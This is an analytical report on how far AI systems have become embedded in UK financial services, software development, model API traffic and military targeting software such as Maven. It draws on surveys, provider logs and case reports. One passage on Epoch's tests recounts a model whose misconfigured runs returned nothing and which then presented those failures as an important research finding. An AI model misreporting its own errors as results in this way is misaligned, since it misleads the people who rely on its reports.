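The Bank of England is Britain's central bank and supervises the largest financial firms, while the FCA regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets. On October 26, they published the results of their fourth survey of the industry, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, and that 105 of them completed the full version, which had detailed questions about AI agents. About 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators caution that the respondents and the scope of the survey changed, so these figures don't show exactly how fast adoption grew.

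The surveys also define AI broadly. In the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the most common type of model was gradient boosting, which makes predictions by combining many simple decision trees. It accounted for 32% of uses, while transformers, the design behind today's language models, accounted for 10%. In the 2026 edition, generative AI made up 56% of reported systems. So the earlier surveys mostly describe conventional statistical models, and the 2026 one describes a mixture.

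Some of the percentages are shares of firms and others are shares of AI systems, which are very different measures. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, notes that almost half the firms reported ten or fewer systems, while the ten firms with the most systems accounted for 43% of the total. A share of systems therefore mostly reflects a few heavy users, while a share of firms gives a small fund manager the same weight as a high-street bank. Neither measures how much of the country's money passes through the systems.

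### How much authority firms give AI agents

The full survey asked what firms let their agents do. The number of firms in the last column is worked out from the percentages.

| What the agents do | Share of firms | Approximate number out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
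| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to 150% because many firms had agents of more than one kind. Only about two firms had agents with broad autonomy, which is strong evidence that AI agents don't yet coordinate British finance, at least among the firms that answered.

An agent in the second row, which follows predefined rules, can act without asking anyone each time, so it has some authority in the sense used here. How much authority it has depends on the rules. One rule might be to reset the password of any employee who passes an identity check. Another might be to block any payment that scores above 90 for fraud, which could stop thousands of people from paying their rent. The four levels measure how much judgment an agent may use, so they don't show how much damage it can do.

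In answer to another question, at most 9% of firms (about nine) expected to give agents sensitive jobs like placing trades, starting payments or signing off outcomes for customers, even counting deployments planned for the following year. Automated messages to customers were more common, at 16%, or 34% with planned deployments, and the most widely used agents were for office productivity and coding. Large American institutions are cautious too. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades on its own, according to a November Financial Times report cited in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article.

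The regulators' 2024 report also gives a figure of 2% for full autonomy, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 2024 figure was a share of all AI uses, while the 2026 one is a share of firms with a particular kind of agent. In 2024, 55% of uses already involved some automated decision-making, much of it presumably by conventional models like the gradient-boosted ones, which the newer questions about agents don't cover.

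Other surveys report much wider use of autonomous agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, reported in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. So about 58% of the firms surveyed had autonomous agents, compared with 2% in the British survey. Different samples may explain part of the gap, but different definitions of "autonomy" probably explain more. If the term includes acting within fixed rules, the British figure is at least 46%.

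Officials expect this authority to grow. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, published in July 2026, describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports that Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has said that having a person involved in every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". This matches the previous section's prediction that people will stop checking properly or lose out to competitors who check less. The 9% figure covers plans for only one year, so it can't settle whether the prediction is right, but it suggests that competition hasn't yet overcome firms' caution about moving money.

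### Important systems and their suppliers

The regulators ask firms to rate each AI system's materiality, meaning its impact on the business. Under the 2024 survey's definition, firms can take into account quantities such as the value of the assets or the number of customers involved, as well as the system's purpose and how much it informs business decisions. They also consider the potential effect on their solvency and financial performance. An insurer would probably give a high rating to a model that prices all of its car policies and a low rating to one that summarises meetings.

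Between 2024 and 2026, the share of systems with high materiality fell from 16% to about 7%, but Wraight says their absolute number rose. The total number of systems must therefore have more than doubled. Most of the new systems are in areas where firms think little is at stake, which seems to give the sceptics some support. Operations and IT grew from around 22% of systems to 31%, and no other area exceeded 11%.

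Outside suppliers provided 39% of all systems in 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and their share of important, or "high-materiality", systems rose from 35% to 53%. If the firms surveyed in 2024 had 1,000 systems in total, the firms surveyed in 2026 would have needed at least about 2,300 for the number of high-materiality systems to have risen.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI systems | 1,000 | 2,300 |
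| High-materiality systems | 160 | 161 |
| of which from third parties | 56 | 85 |
| of which in-house | 104 | 76 |

In this example, the number of important systems from outside suppliers rises by half, from 56 to 85, while their share of all systems falls from 5.6% to 3.7%. The same data can therefore be cited to show that AI is mostly peripheral or that dependence on it is growing. The rise in number could come from the larger sample, because 66% more firms responded in 2026. Sample size less easily explains why firms' own systems went from a majority of those they consider most important to slightly less than half.

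The third-party figures may also leave out some dependence on model providers. In the 2024 survey, a system counted as third-party if an outside company carried out most of its development or deployment. A bank that wrote its own fraud-detection agent but used an OpenAI model to check every payment might reasonably have called that system in-house, even though it would stop working if the model became unavailable.

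Materiality is an imperfect measure of whether a system is a hub. Each firm rates its own systems, mainly by their effect on the firm, but a system is critical infrastructure because of its effect on everyone else. A rating can also reflect the harm from wrong answers more than the harm from an outage. An insurer whose car insurance pricing model goes down for a day can use yesterday's prices, but it could go bankrupt if the model misprices policies for a year without anyone noticing. An outage in a routine system that unlocks staff accounts might do more harm than one in the pricing model.

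The firms closest to being infrastructure seemed to use AI least. In 2024, only 57% of respondents in the group that includes exchanges and payment companies used AI, compared with 95% of insurers and 94% of international banks. Firms rated only 12% of their uses of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most chatbots, as highly material, compared with 16% of all their AI uses. These figures are two years old and may be out of date, but they fit the view that AI spreads last to the places where errors are most dangerous.

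### Cloud providers

The cloud is the most concentrated layer. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in 2026. In 2024, when the regulators asked each firm to list its top three suppliers, the leading three made up 73% of the cloud providers named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. The figure for model providers had risen from 18% in 2022 but was still well below the figure for cloud providers.

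A high share doesn't by itself show that a supplier is hard to replace, because that depends on whether customers can switch. Suppose 100 banks use only the three biggest clouds. Those three have 100% of the relationships whether each bank uses all three and can move work between them, which gives it two backups, or uses just one and has no backup.

The best proof that a bank can replace a supplier would be a tested plan for moving to another supplier or bringing the work in-house. An untested plan may work, but the bank doesn't know that yet. Even a tested plan may take months to carry out, so it would help if a supplier doubled its prices but not if the supplier had a sudden outage.

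Replacing a system is also harder when the firm doesn't understand it. A bank that can't say exactly what its current fraud model does, for example, will have trouble establishing that a new one does the same. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for the systems they had built, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. The most common governance difficulty, at 54%, was applying the usual model risk checks to suppliers' models. In a separate 2025 exercise with around 140 firms, the FCA heard that firms struggle to judge whether suppliers' use of AI fits the firms' own risk rules (MLex, *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance*, 2026).

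Firms expect this exposure to grow. About 40% of firms rate critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern today, and 63% expect to do so within one to three years. The government has already brought four cloud companies under the critical third parties regime.

Firms have correctly predicted the direction of change on these questions but overestimated its pace. In 2024, they expected critical third-party dependencies to increase more than any other systemic risk, and suppliers' share of important systems then rose sharply. But firms have added AI systems more slowly than they expected. Of the firms using AI in 2024, 56% had ten or fewer uses, and they expected this share to fall to 31% within three years. Two years later, it is still almost half, although a different set of firms answered.

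### Cambridge's global survey

The foreword to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes AI as "rapidly becoming a central, structural component" of global finance. Its survey covers 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions: 203 fintechs (technology-based financial companies, often young ones), 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 central banks and other regulators. Among the financial firms, 81% are adopting AI at some level and 40% describe their adoption as advanced. But only 14% currently see AI as transformational for their strategy and competitive position, which is hard to reconcile with the foreword unless it is mainly describing a change still under way.

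The sample probably overstates adoption, because fintechs outnumber traditional institutions in it and 19% of fintechs have reached the most advanced stage, compared with 6% of traditional institutions. Yet an outage at one large bank would usually affect more people than an outage at dozens of start-ups. Firms can also count as advanced without spending heavily or using AI deeply. More than half of the financial firms spend under $100,000 a year on AI yet report high maturity in generative and agentic AI.

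Beyond their headline figures, the two surveys have similar findings on authority. Cambridge found that 52% of financial firms are adopting AI agents, including 29% that are still running pilots and 23% that have gone further. Four of the five most common uses of AI are internal, led by process automation. By contrast, the trade body techUK's report on British industry, *Agents of Change* (2026), insists that the deployments it documents, such as agents that detect fraud in live contact centres, are production systems and not pilots. Both accounts can be accurate, because techUK selected successful deployments to show what is possible, while Cambridge measured how common adoption was among its respondents.

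The Cambridge survey breaks down use by model provider, which the published British figures don't. It found that 63% of firms have internal workflows that run on an outside company's foundation model. OpenAI is the most common provider, used by 76% of financial firms, followed by Google at 57%, Anthropic at 35% and the Chinese company DeepSeek at 15%. These shares add up to 183%, so many firms must use at least two providers and would already have an account with a competitor if OpenAI disappeared.

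This suggests that firms could replace one model with another, but the evidence is limited because a firm may use OpenAI's model for customer service and Google's for searching documents without having tried either on the other task. The alternative models may also run on the same cloud. The three largest cloud providers serve more than 80% of the firms in the Cambridge survey, which is consistent with the British result, although the Cambridge figure measures firms and the British figure measures relationships. Older institutions have some protection from this concentration, since 39% of them rely on their own machines or local clouds, compared with 23% of fintechs.

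Traditional institutions are also the most worried about losing human skills, with about 60% concerned about the loss of human oversight and "collective forgetting", compared with 42% of regulators. Regulators worry more about concentration, which concerns 43% of them and 28% of the industry. Each group may be noticing the risk it is best placed to see, since a bank knows when its last expert in a process retires and a regulator can see when 50 banks have signed with the same supplier.

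### How both sides can use the same data

A sceptic can read the British survey as showing that the industry uses AI nearly everywhere except where it could do serious harm, and that the 53% figure reflects a problem with outsourcing more than with AI. Banks have bought important software from other companies for decades. If a bank replaces a supplier's old fraud system with the same supplier's AI-based one, the survey records another important third-party AI system, but the bank depends on its supplier no more than before. The published figures don't show what each new system replaced, so they can't rule out this explanation.

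Supporters of the hub view can answer that a business can depend on an AI without giving it authority. Suppose a bank uses AI to sort 10,000 suspicious-transaction alerts a day and pass the worst 200 to its staff, who make every decision. The AI only advises, so it belongs in the lowest category of the table of agents. But if it stops working, the bank has 10,000 unsorted alerts and only enough staff to read 200, so it must either hold payments or let through ones that nobody has checked. Limiting the AI's authority therefore protects the bank much less from an outage than from the AI acting wrongly on its own.

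This example also suggests that the disagreement could be settled for a given system by checking whether the bank has kept another way to sort alerts. If last year's rules-based software is still installed and someone still maintains it, the AI is a very useful but peripheral tool. techUK makes a similar argument about whole countries. Wraight reports its view that British finance can be sovereign without owning its technology, as long as it has capability, control and choice. That seems right in principle, but firms that know little about their suppliers' systems may find that choice hard to use. techUK is also an industry association whose members sell technology, so it has an obvious interest in playing down the need to own it.

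For now, the evidence favors a middle position. British financial firms give AI little authority over money and plan to keep it that way for at least a year. They have become more dependent on outside suppliers for their important AI systems, and the suppliers that look most like hubs are cloud companies. Most of these companies were already central before the current wave of AI, but AI may well be making them more so by giving banks another reason to send them work.

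### What self-reports leave out

The British regulators publish anonymous totals, which don't show whether firms rely on the same supplier, one of the most important facts about hubs. If ten large banks each reported one critical AI system from an outside supplier, the published share would be the same whether they used ten suppliers or one. No individual bank could tell either, because it can't see its rivals' contracts.

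Firms can also report only the AI they know they use. In 2024, respondents named "hidden" models, those embedded in other products, among the risks they expected to grow fastest. For example, accounting software that a bank bought in 2022 might gain an AI component in a routine update in 2026, and the person filling in the survey would have no particular reason to list it. Suppliers also have their own suppliers, so a bank may not be able to tell from its contract with a fraud-detection company whose model that company uses.

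The answers may also depend on who is asking. A bank has reason to sound careful when its supervisor asks how much freedom it gives AI agents, and ambitious when a technology company or an investor asks. Firms can also report their policies more easily than their practice. In the British survey, 94% of firms that completed the full version had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews.

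In the Cambridge survey, 55% of financial firms, and 76% of large institutions, found it difficult to measure the value of the AI they had deployed. These firms are also unlikely to know what they would lose without it. A more useful survey would ask for facts instead of opinions, such as how many hours, if any, each payment service ran last year with its AI switched off.

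## Records of AI use in writing and running software

Software companies record every change to their code, and model providers log the requests they serve. Unlike surveys, these records don't rely on people remembering or guessing how much they use AI. Code repositories mostly show AI being used to write software (build-time use). Providers' logs also include requests from live services (run-time use), and the two kinds of use are often hard to separate.

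### How much code AI writes

Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, batches of proposed changes that a colleague can review before they join the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company that makes customer-support software for other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-created work, up from almost none before the order.

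This is probably near the top of the range, since the company did not limit spending on AI tools and already favoured them. The label also doesn't show how much a person contributed to each change.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a much lower figure, with traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests in open-source projects run by 224 organisations that work on AI. That is a minimum, because a programmer who copies code from a chat window may leave no trace. An older study in the journal Science examined more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 developers in the programming language Python. It used a classifier, a program trained on examples of human and AI code to tell them apart. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, AI had helped write around a third of new functions (self-contained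 blocks of code) in the United States by the end of 2024. A classifier can detect unlabelled AI code, but it can also mistake human code for AI code.

| Source | What it counts | How it identifies AI use | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Pull requests at one company, April 2026 | The company's own label | About 90% |
| *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* | Pull requests in open-source AI projects | Traces left by AI tools | At least 17% |
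| Utrecht University | New US functions in Python, end of 2024 | A trained classifier | About a third |

All three figures are for new code, but a company mostly runs on code it already has. The codebase that He and colleagues studied grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026. Even if AI had written every added line, it would have written 38% of the total, not counting any old lines it replaced. A bank could truthfully report that AI writes nearly all of its new code even if programmers wrote most of the code that moves its money years ago.

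Counts of lines of code are even harder to interpret. The evaluation group METR (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its Mythos model led staff to merge eight times as many lines of code, but warns that it is hard to infer research productivity from code output. A model may write 500 lines where a programmer would have written 100.

### More code, but fewer extra releases

The company in He and colleagues' study reached its target. Active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. They don't seem to have done this by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

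AI may not explain the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to colleagues in the same months, and estimated that adoption multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred for everyone at once in early 2026 and may or may not be due to AI. If AI disappeared and developers went back to their old pace, the company would therefore lose between a third and a half of its new pull requests. Its existing software would keep running, except for features that call a model.

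The company has also shown that it can replace a coding tool. It used Cursor at first, brought in Claude Code around the time of the order, and dropped Cursor in February 2026, while output kept rising. This is weaker evidence that it could replace a model, because several coding tools can run on the same model, and the company's logs don't record which model each developer used.

The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, although counting reverts misses defects that nobody has noticed. Reverts per developer still rose 1.4-fold because there were more changes overall.

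The effect on code review is more worrying. Total pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The changes in volume make a large difference here:

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 (approximate) |
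|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| With a written comment from a person | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but about nine times as many changes went in without any human review. This is some of the best evidence that build-time use can become a deep dependence. If AI disappeared, the company would lose its main way of writing and reviewing code, and its staff would have to maintain code that many of them had never read.

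*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found a similar but smaller difference in the open-source data. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, and the rate for those with it was typically 8 percentage points lower. But this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for most of it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined AI's effects from writing code through to releasing software. They combined records for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, with data on those developers' AI use, and compared AI users with similar developers. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total gain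 to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (versions published for others to use) by 30%.

The trade publication LeadDev reports slightly different numbers from the same research, with lines of code up 741%, pull requests up 65% and releases up 20%. In both versions, most of the gain disappears before the software reaches users.

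Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links, meaning steps that still depend on people, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value this low means that they mostly can't. A standard formula shows the effect. Suppose that AI's contribution $A$ and human effort $H$ both start at 1 and matter equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is:

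$$Y = \left(\frac{A^{-3} + H^{-3}}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If AI work $A$ rises 180%, from 1 to 2.8, while human effort $H$ stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by only 26%. Raising output further would require more human effort or a process that needs less of it.

The gap between commits and releases suggests that AI is embedded much more deeply in writing code than in delivering software. If these developers lost AI and returned to their previous habits, their commits would fall by about 64%, but their releases by only 23%. Few people seem to rely on the extra software. Across four app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. However, public repositories and app stores don't show the internal software of banks, hospitals and power companies, which matters more for infrastructure.

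Companies may also remove the weak links by automating them. The company that He and colleagues studied had too few reviewers, so it automated much of the reviewing. If others automate testing and approval, releases could catch up with commits, and fewer people would understand what their company releases. A narrowing gap between commits and releases would therefore suggest that companies are becoming more dependent on AI as well as more productive.

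For now, older systems may slow the spread of AI in software work. In repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44%. In older ones, the estimated gain was 12% and could have been due to chance. Newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the only cause. But much critical infrastructure runs on old code, which is a reason to expect AI to take over maintaining it later than building new apps.

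### What AI agents can do without help

OpenAI's records of its own staff show what people delegate when they have almost unlimited access to the best models. The 46% success rate mentioned earlier applies only to tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That rate had doubled from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), while the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. These figures count only tasks that agents finished without human intervention.

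OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign. If they have learned what agents do well and now assign only those tasks, the success rate would rise even without better agents. If they now assign harder tasks, the figures would understate the improvement.

The type of task seems to matter more than its length. The figures mentioned earlier, 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models, cover August to mid-October. They suggest that agents are much better at monitoring this infrastructure than at building it. An engineer can check whether a monitoring agent's alarm is real, but it is harder to check that new serving code will work under heavy traffic, and a mistake there could affect every customer.

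Monitoring is also a run-time task, so an outage would disrupt it immediately. As with the bank's fraud alerts in the previous section, the harm would depend on whether the company had kept its older automatic alarms.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The researchers graded the results against the criteria they would use for an employee, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely automate the task. In October, the two leading models averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised everything the models produced.

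Some of the mistakes were basic. In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An agent that misread a fault in a power company's sensors in this way could do more harm than one that produced nothing.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. None met the standard. But Epoch's tests leave out some of AI's successes. Epoch had removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the models will always appear to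 fail at everything, even as Epoch delegates more work to them.

People can also come to depend on agents that often fail. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays per workday of human labour by mid-August. Staff still guided them closely, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. But several teams that used to hold sessions to help colleagues fix their experiments reported falling attendance, and one team stopped holding them. This is a small example of the anticipatory disinvestment described earlier, in which people let the alternative to AI lapse. The team could presumably restart its sessions, but that gets harder once the people who ran them have moved on.

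OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. EconoTimes reports that the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. The question was hypothetical, but it comes closer to measuring the loss from removing AI than asking whether AI is "important", because the answers are amounts of computing power and staff. They suggest that research at the companies that build AI would slow down a lot without it, but they don't show that ChatGPT would stop working.

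### What traffic to the models shows

People can use a model through a chat window, or a program can send it requests through an API (application programming interface). Every service that uses a provider's model at run time needs something like an API, so API traffic seems a good place to look for run-time use. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through its API followed a pattern of automation, compared with about 50% of use on its chat site. In automation, the user hands over a task instead of working through it with the model. Anthropic (2026), which covers one week in February, found that collaborative use had since increased slightly in both places.

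But a high rate of automation on the API doesn't mean that live services depend on Claude, because requests from programmers' coding agents also go through the API, and those are build-time use. The Decoder reports that coding made up 35% of Claude's use in February and was moving from the chat site to the API, where Claude Code accounted for a growing share.

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls from its API, meaning requests by the model to use a tool such as a database or an email program. Nearly half were for software engineering, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percent at most. The sample overrepresents work with many small steps, such as editing files, so software engineering's share of customers is probably lower than its share of calls.

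Traffic is also a poor guide to importance. Suppose a hospital sends 200 prescriptions a day to a model that checks for dangerous combinations of drugs. If each check uses 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and a million tokens cost $10, the hospital spends $2 a day. OpenAI values its median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day, or 1,200 times as much. An outage would delay the researcher's experiments but could harm the hospital's patients, even though the hospital's use would be too small to see in a chart of traffic.

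The same problem affects estimates of how traffic divides among providers. A provider serving a few thousand programmers could handle more tokens than one serving every hospital in the country. Each provider's logs also cover only its own models, and the API figures in Anthropic (2026), the June edition of its index, include only requests sent directly to the company, so they would omit a bank that uses Claude through a cloud provider.

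Routing services such as OpenRouter, which send customers' requests to models from many companies, can compare providers directly. But their customers have already made it easy to switch models, so the services' records would tend to make models look easier to replace than they are for a bank with a single supplier.

### How long agents work, and who checks them

Most agents don't work alone for long. In late 2025 and early 2026, the median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent started working to when it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users had joined.

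Heavy users get more work out of agents by running several at once. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the top 1% of daily Codex agent users within the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to seven or eight agents running throughout an eight-hour day. By May, about a quarter of sampled individual users outside the company had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. An AI model estimated these times, and a user who made one such request counts the same as one who makes them daily.

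People check agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to supervise the agent as it works instead of approving each step in advance. This works for code because a programmer can undo a bad edit, but it would work less well for payments, which are harder to reverse.

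The product an agent runs in also affects its authority. The June edition of Anthropic's index found that when people wrote blog posts with Claude in a chat, the median conversation had 13 rounds. In Claude Code, the median session had a single human prompt. Claude Code had more autonomy even when the same family of models ran both products. So companies could give AI more authority by changing the software around it, without waiting for a better model.

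In the API data, about 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, or about 8,000 of almost a million calls. The share with a person involved fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, which suggests that supervision is weakest for the tasks that are hardest to supervise.

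Anthropic also had Claude rate the risk and autonomy of each call from 1 to 10. Automated checks on whether systems were working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Installing fixes on live web applications scored 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk. In these two examples, agents had more freedom to watch live systems than to change them, which fits OpenAI's finding that agents succeed more often at monitoring than at writing serving code. Agents that traded cryptocurrency scored 7.7 for autonomy, although Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

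These ratings come from one provider's model and cover only that provider's traffic, and they may already be out of date. OpenAI's median researcher used about $600 of agent time a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Part of that increase may come from more expensive models, but use of agents is changing faster than studies of it are published.

The logs also contain little information about coordinating use, in which AI directs other systems. Anthropic can see individual tool calls from its API customers, but it cannot reliably connect them into a longer process. With the bank's payment agent from earlier sections, for example, Anthropic might see one call that looks up a name on a sanctions list and another that releases $900, without knowing that the second depended on the first. It might also miss an employee approving the payment afterwards in the bank's own software.

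### Mapping which services depend on which models

A dependency map could show what is missing from the logs. *Ecosystem Graphs*, an early map of the AI industry by Stanford researchers, links each dataset, model and application to everything its makers needed to build it. For example, Microsoft built its 365 Copilot assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4 and then added Copilot to Word. To find out what an outage at OpenAI would affect, a user can start at OpenAI's API and follow the links to every product built on it, then to the products built on those. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, listed the effects of an OpenAI outage among the questions the map should help answer.

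The method finds everything that an outage might affect, but it exaggerates the damage. It would include Word, even though people can write documents in Word without Copilot. It also doesn't distinguish between what a product needs to be built and what it needs to run. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, depends on LAION-5B, the image collection used to train it, but a finished copy would still work if the collection disappeared. If OpenAI's API went down, a product that calls it would lose the features that depend on it within seconds.

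Two of the four hubs that Stanford HAI identified in the map, The Pile and P3, were datasets, so losing them would have hindered new models without stopping existing ones. The third was Google's PaLM model, which supported the company's work on robotics, medicine and mathematical reasoning. Google has since replaced it with Gemini, so at least one apparent hub could be replaced, given time and a willing owner. The fourth, the ChatGPT API, is the closest to a hub in the stricter sense used here, but the map doesn't record whether each product that used it had another model ready.

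No complete map of which services call which models exists, mainly because nobody has all the information. A provider knows which accounts send it requests, but one account may belong to a software company that serves 500 hospitals. Those hospitals, like the banks in the previous section, may not know whose model their supplier uses. The supplier could link the hospitals to the model, but it has little reason to publish its contracts, and a full list of hospitals that rely on one model would also help attackers. Stanford's map relied on volunteers to add entries, so it could include only what companies had made public.

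Agents make mapping harder because their links can change from one task to the next. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting models to tools, an agent can choose among the tools its owner has made available. Someone mapping these links could learn which connections are possible from a list of public MCP servers, but would need the owner's private logs to learn which ones the agent uses. For example, a bank's agent might call an outside identity-checking service only for large payments from abroad. The bank might not need that service for weeks, so someone who mapped its traffic on an ordinary day would miss the link.

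## Case reports from government, defence and utilities

Accounts of individual deployments sometimes show what would happen if a model became unavailable, whereas traffic logs show only how often programs call it. The most informative account so far is military. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had to remove a language model from software it was using to fight a war, and two lawsuits made some of the details public.

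### What Maven does

Maven Smart System is map-based software that the American military uses to find targets and plan strikes. Its main supplier is Palantir, the data contractor mentioned earlier. One of the fullest public accounts is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank. It draws on official demonstrations, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents. A strike planned in Maven goes roughly like this:

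1. Maven gathers drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents onto one map. In 2024, the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had 179 data sources.
2. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst checks the label.
4. A recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could make the strike. The user can compare them by time, distance and fuel.
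5. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

Staff used to do this with eight or nine separate systems, moving detections between them by hand. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps with Maven needed about 20 people to match the best targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Maven scores high on loss on removal because, although the older method still exists in principle, the corps would need about 100 times as many people to keep up the same pace.

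Maven's authority is harder to judge. People check the labels and order the strikes, so formally it only advises. But CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before. At that rate, an average of one target every 86 seconds, the military now plans faster than people could sustain without the software. The average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a decision, because many teams presumably worked in parallel and planners may have chosen some targets long before.

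Maven is widely used, but its current number of users is uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command, or regional headquarters, uses it. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS extrapolated a figure of roughly 80,000 a year later from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

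### Where the language model sits

Most of those five steps don't need a language model. Palantir connects one to Maven through a separate software layer, its Artificial Intelligence Platform. Users can then ask questions about the battlefield in plain language, analyse uploaded documents and build their own assistants. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that the model can also find patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. Another feature helps staff apply rules on sharing intelligence with allies.

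The evidence for these functions is uneven. The list of tools comes from Palantir's own unpublished documents, and a 2023 Palantir demonstration used a fictional scenario and included features the company was still planning. An anonymous official told Manson that the language model makes targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, Maven is 50 times faster than the old methods with the language model and 10 times faster without it, so removing the model would slow targeting a great deal but not stop it.

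Until 2026, that model was Anthropic's Claude. It was reportedly used in the Iran campaign, and ARI cites a March 4 Washington Post article whose headline called Claude "central" to the campaign. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that the military used Claude in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela, although exactly how it was used remains classified. Claude probably played a part in Iran, since it supplied Maven's language features at the time. But the figure of 1,000 targets covers all of Maven, and most of the increase could have come from computer vision and from having everything on one map.

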